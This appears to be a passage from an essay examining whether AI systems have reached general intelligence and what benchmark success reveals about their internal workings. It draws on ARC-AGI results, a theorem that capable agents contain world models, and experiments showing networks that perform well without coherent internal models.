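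However, the proofs' dependence on training is a poor reason to dismiss them. Mathematicians also practise on solved problems for years before they solve open ones, and people regard that as intelligence. The proofs show that generalisation within a field can go beyond everything in the training data. If Ruthenis's tree of procedures can prove the Riemann hypothesis, the ability to create new procedures matters less for mathematics than the essay implied.

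### Has general intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that language models already had general intelligence. They defined it as breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and science, with enough depth in each. Under this definition, a system need not be perfect or resemble a person, and it need not be able to do everything, since no individual person can.

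Chollet and colleagues had written a month earlier that AGI had not arrived. Their definition is about acquiring skills efficiently, while Chen and colleagues' is close to broad skill. A widely trained system could meet Chen's definition and fail Chollet's, so much of the disagreement is about which property should be called AGI.

The dispute is also partly about facts. In March, the best models scored 0.5 per cent on games that people could learn in minutes. This was a problem for Chen and colleagues even by their own standard, because it is hard to call a system's practical reasoning human-level if it can't work out what a key does in a game. By September, this objection was much weaker.

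That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It compares GPT-6 Astra's results with many proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to one in which a robot makes coffee. In reply to Huang, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited a test he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which requires a system to complete at least eight of ten very different tasks.

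The society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which only helped to formalise and check the proof. Astra's own results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure unevenness exactly.

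ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of actions, whereas a job or a research programme may have none of these. This caution is reasonable, and it is not just a reaction to Astra's results, since ARC Prize stated it in advance.

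In 2024, Chollet proposed a different criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Applying it does not require knowing what a system trained on, because test designers can keep trying new tasks. But they might run out of ideas while AI still has weaknesses. The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-4, may also depart from the criterion. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in early 2027 with a focus on inventing new ideas. If ordinary people also find that hard, failing the test would not show that a model lacks something people have.

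### What a more telling test would need

A new kind of test is most informative when it is given to models that developers finished before they knew its format. Once they know it, a rising score may reflect either better learning or better preparation. GPT-6 Astra came out long after the first ARC-AGI-3 games, so its score could reflect either. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will be more informative if the models can keep their reasoning and people take the test under the same conditions.

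Independent auditors could make later scores useful as well, if developers gave them access to training data. For each test game, an auditor could look for the most similar training environment, perhaps by adapting the foundation's check, which measures how much shorter one program for two games is than two separate programs. The auditor would then plot the system's scores against each game's distance from its closest training environment. Scores should fall more steeply with distance for a widely trained system than for a more general one.

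Another option is to train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it to make later discoveries. The date is hard to choose. If the discoveries came a year later, most of the necessary ideas may already have been in print. If they came 80 years later, nearly all people would fail, so we would learn little from a model's failure.

The most direct experiment would be to leave an entire field out of training. Researchers could train two identical models, one on everything and one on everything except board games, then teach both to play chess and record how much practice each needed. If the second model learned chess from a rulebook and a few dozen games, as a person can, it would be hard to attribute that to training on chess. The experiment would be expensive with a leading model, and removing every trace of chess from the web data would take a lot of work, but researchers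 could start with smaller models and games that people seldom write about.

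## What does success on many tasks show about a system's inner workings?

Test scores measure a system's outputs, and two systems can produce the same outputs in very different ways. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which the machine's replies make sense. After each message, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test that fits into an hour, but only by looking up answers. Block concluded that behaviour alone can't make a system intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces the behaviour.

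Nobody could build Block's machine. If ten different words could sensibly come next at every point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> possible 100-word conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This doesn't undermine Block's argument, because the list is finite and the machine only has to be conceivable. But a real network with a trillion weights can't store such a list, so if it converses well, it must use rules that each cover a vast number of conversations. Those rules could be a few deep principles or millions of narrow rules of thumb, since the network has room for either.

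### A theorem about capable agents

One kind of success does guarantee something about what is inside a system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must contain a world model (information that predicts what its environment will do next) if it does well enough on a diverse set of goals that take several steps. The proof makes three kinds of assumption:

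- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change (a Markov environment). Every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions.
- A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals string these together, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.
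- The agent's success rate on every goal up to depth *n* is at least a fixed fraction of the best rate that any agent could achieve. Researchers call the shortfall regret, so this is an agent with bounded regret.

The agent's choices then determine the probability of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

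- $P$ is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.
- $\hat{P}$ is the estimate of that probability from the agent's choices.
- $n$ is the greatest depth of goal at which the agent meets the standard.
- $\delta$ is the largest shortfall allowed. If it is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent.

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for a poor agent. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent has a $\delta$ of 0.9, so it needs goals about ten times as deep to give the same guarantee as a perfect one. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. For a transition that happens one time in a hundred, a perfect record on goals of depth 201 guarantees an error of at most about 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while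 knowing almost nothing about unusual events.

### Reading the model out of an agent's choices

Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes and always closes again afterwards. A researcher wants to recover that figure without looking inside the robot or watching the door. She asks the robot to achieve either of two goals:

- Flash a green light, then push the closed door ten times and have it open **at most *k* times**.
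- Flash a red light, then push the closed door ten times and have it open **more than *k* times**.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the light it flashes is in effect a bet. The researcher repeats the offer with different values of *k* and notes the value at which the light changes. The chances come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in ten independent attempts.

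| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7. (The published algorithm first subtracts half a push, which gives 0.65.) The exact match is partly luck, since any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would also put the switch at 7. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the robot has to flash the light and then, for each push, reach the door and get the right result. With *n* = 21 and no shortfall, the formula allows an error of up to 0.145. A thousand pushes would reduce that to about 0.014.

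An imperfect robot may switch early or late, but only within limits. If it has to succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. It couldn't choose green at 5, because its chance of success would be 15 per cent, less than half of the best robot's 85 per cent.

The researcher can recover the probabilities for the whole building by repeating this for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error fell from about 0.16 to 0.03. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment tested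 whether the method can extract a model, not whether one arises in a system that wasn't designed to learn one.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a machine like Block's. A giant table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would flash the same lights as the robot, and the researcher could extract the same probabilities from it. The theorem guarantees that the information is present somewhere in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. This is a weaker sense of "world model" than many people have in mind, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds that researchers already apply the term to anything from video generators to learned simulators.

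### Agents that look one step ahead, or can't see where they are

An agent that pursues only immediate results is an exception. If pushing opens the door 70 per cent of the time and pulling opens it 20 per cent of the time, an agent that wants the door open at the next step needs to know only that pushing is better. It would make the same choice if the figures were 90 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no limit on what any single probability could be. An agent needs a world model for goals with several steps, where it has to compare one chain of events with another.

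Their proof assumed an agent that never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between red and green would always succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

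The result for partly observed environments is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot with a broken camera can still flash a light and then wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It must know how likely the door is to open, but it needn't know its own location or notice that it has achieved the goal. This works because the goals refer to what happens in the environment. If they referred to what the camera shows, the robot could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the door. The result might also fail if slow solutions counted for less, since wandering would then be a bad strategy.

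Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough, so an agent doesn't have to master an enormous range of goals before its choices reveal a world model. Instead of counting openings, the researcher can ask the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. A perfect robot prefers three openings in a row (0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 0.343) to one failure (0.3), but prefers one failure to four openings in a row (0.240). From these two choices, the researcher can tell that the probability of an opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

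### Good directions from a bad map

Other experiments have found systems whose good performance depends on much less. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained three transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, without giving them a map. Each example contained a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One transformer was trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and one on random wandering.

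By ordinary tests, all three networks had learned the streets. Nearly every turn they gave was legal, and the first network found the shortest route on 97 per cent of new journeys. The researchers then tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. These maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors can't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one.

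The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a valid route to the destination. The table shows the share of journeys that the networks still completed legally.

| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
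| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first two networks resemble Alice, who memorised her routes through town, more than Beth, who studied a map. The third did far better, probably because random routes include turns that no sensible driver would take. It also had the most training data, but data and size don't seem to be the main reason. The second network was as large as the third and had ten times as many training routes as the first, but it handled detours slightly worse than the first.

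Varied training therefore made the network's navigation more robust, but it still didn't produce a coherent map. When two routes led to the same intersection, the third network should have allowed the same onward journeys from both, but about half the time it didn't.

Tests of the next step can miss such faults because many situations allow the same next step. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 high. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

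### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that is proportional to the product of two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. His law also gives information that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network makes the same advance. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

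In a larger version of the test, they searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and some didn't involve distance at all. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law every time. A search for formulas will always return something, even for muddled predictions, so the results don't show that the network had learned five different laws of gravity. But a network that had organised its knowledge around gravity should have done much better.

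Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello made legal moves nearly all the time. When researchers trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Predicting moves had apparently taught the network only enough about the board to work out which moves were legal.

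The same experiments also show that incomplete knowledge can be useful. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to judge which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights. But the first transformer did no better than the second on the researchers' measures of whether a network generalises according to the state of the board, so those measures must fail to capture something useful that it had learned.

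### Do larger or better-designed networks find the law?

Most of the evidence on larger models is old. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other times. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't label the forces as such, so this tested whether the models would recognise a law they had read about many times, not whether they knew it.

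In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a measure of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when they left the same seatings possible. The larger Llama 3 model scored 0.25 and the smaller one 0.18. These models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which can finish most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, so researchers would have to repeat the tests before drawing conclusions about current systems.

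*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a study of small networks, suggests that design matters as well as size. It traces part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. The earlier experiment had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up.

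They then varied how many past positions the network had access to, and checked which quantities they could estimate from its internal activity with a linear formula. A score of 1 would mean a perfect estimate.

| Positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given many past positions, the network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. Given only two, it couldn't fit an ellipse and computed the force instead. The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because using many points made it less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the better score would therefore have meant rejecting the one that computed the force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Their method requires researchers to know in advance which quantity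 to look for.

### The same picture from different wiring

Two networks can behave identically and still differ inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used ordinary training to get new networks to draw the same pictures, including one of a skull.

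The activity of each unit in these networks can be drawn as a picture, which makes their workings unusually easy to inspect. The evolved networks tended to handle each feature in one place and keep different features separate. The trained networks split single features among several disconnected parts and mixed unrelated features together. Kumar and colleagues call this second pattern a fractured entangled representation and compare it to badly written software in which the same code has been copied into many files.

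Since a network's only input is a position in the picture, the picture shows everything the network can output. Testing outputs therefore couldn't reveal how the evolved networks differed from the others. The difference appeared when the researchers changed individual weights, and the evolved networks produced much more meaningful variations on the picture. The kind of disorder found in the other networks could also slow later learning. If a model had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, improving the first wouldn't help the second.

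It is still a hypothesis that large models have this problem. They might avoid it because a language model has to use arithmetic in thousands of settings, whereas a network that draws one skull has no reason to reuse its parts elsewhere. But there is some evidence that language models do arithmetic piecemeal. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the models they studied solved sums with many small heuristics rather than one general procedure. For 47 + 36, one group of units might favour answers in the eighties and another answers ending in 3, which together pick out 83. These heuristics can be very accurate for the numbers they cover but, unlike carrying digits, may fail on longer ones.

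### Why the theorem and the counterexamples are compatible

The route-finding networks don't contradict the theorem, because they succeeded on too narrow a set of goals. They accepted only destinations as goals, and the performance of two of them collapsed when a few turns changed. In Manhattan, a given turn at a given intersection always leads to the same place, so $P$ is always 0 or 1 and the formula allows no error. An agent that met the theorem's conditions there would have to contain a perfect map. If a network's map is wrong, it must fail at some goals in the full set, and the detours were one way to find them.

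The orbit network, by contrast, had a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because it could predict what its environment would do next. But its knowledge wasn't in a form that would help with a new question about the same planets. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers new goals in an environment but not new questions about it. The network also had no goals or actions for the theorem to apply to. Kumar and colleagues' networks are consistent with the theorem too, because it depends only on a network's outputs, not on how tidily the network produces them.

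Richens and colleagues are optimistic about varied training. Because their proof uses only a small set of simple goals, they conclude that an agent can't do well on some sets of simple tasks without learning enough to achieve, in principle, any goal in its environment. They add that this could explain how flexible intelligence evolved without unstable habitats or complex social lives. That goes further than the proof, which establishes what a successful agent must contain but not that training or evolution would produce one. Ngo raises doubts about that step in the hard paths hypothesis. An agent could also contain the information but, like a table of answers, have no way to apply it to goals the table doesn't cover.

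The other limit is that the rules of the environment never change. An agent that has mastered one building hasn't shown that it can handle another, or an unrelated subject such as contract law. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must know what causes what. This takes more knowledge than achieving new goals does. Suppose that turning a valve always makes a boiler heat up and a gauge rise at the same moment. An agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the boiler moves the gauge or the gauge controls the boiler. But if someone jams the gauge, the agent needs to know which is true to predict whether the boiler will still heat up.
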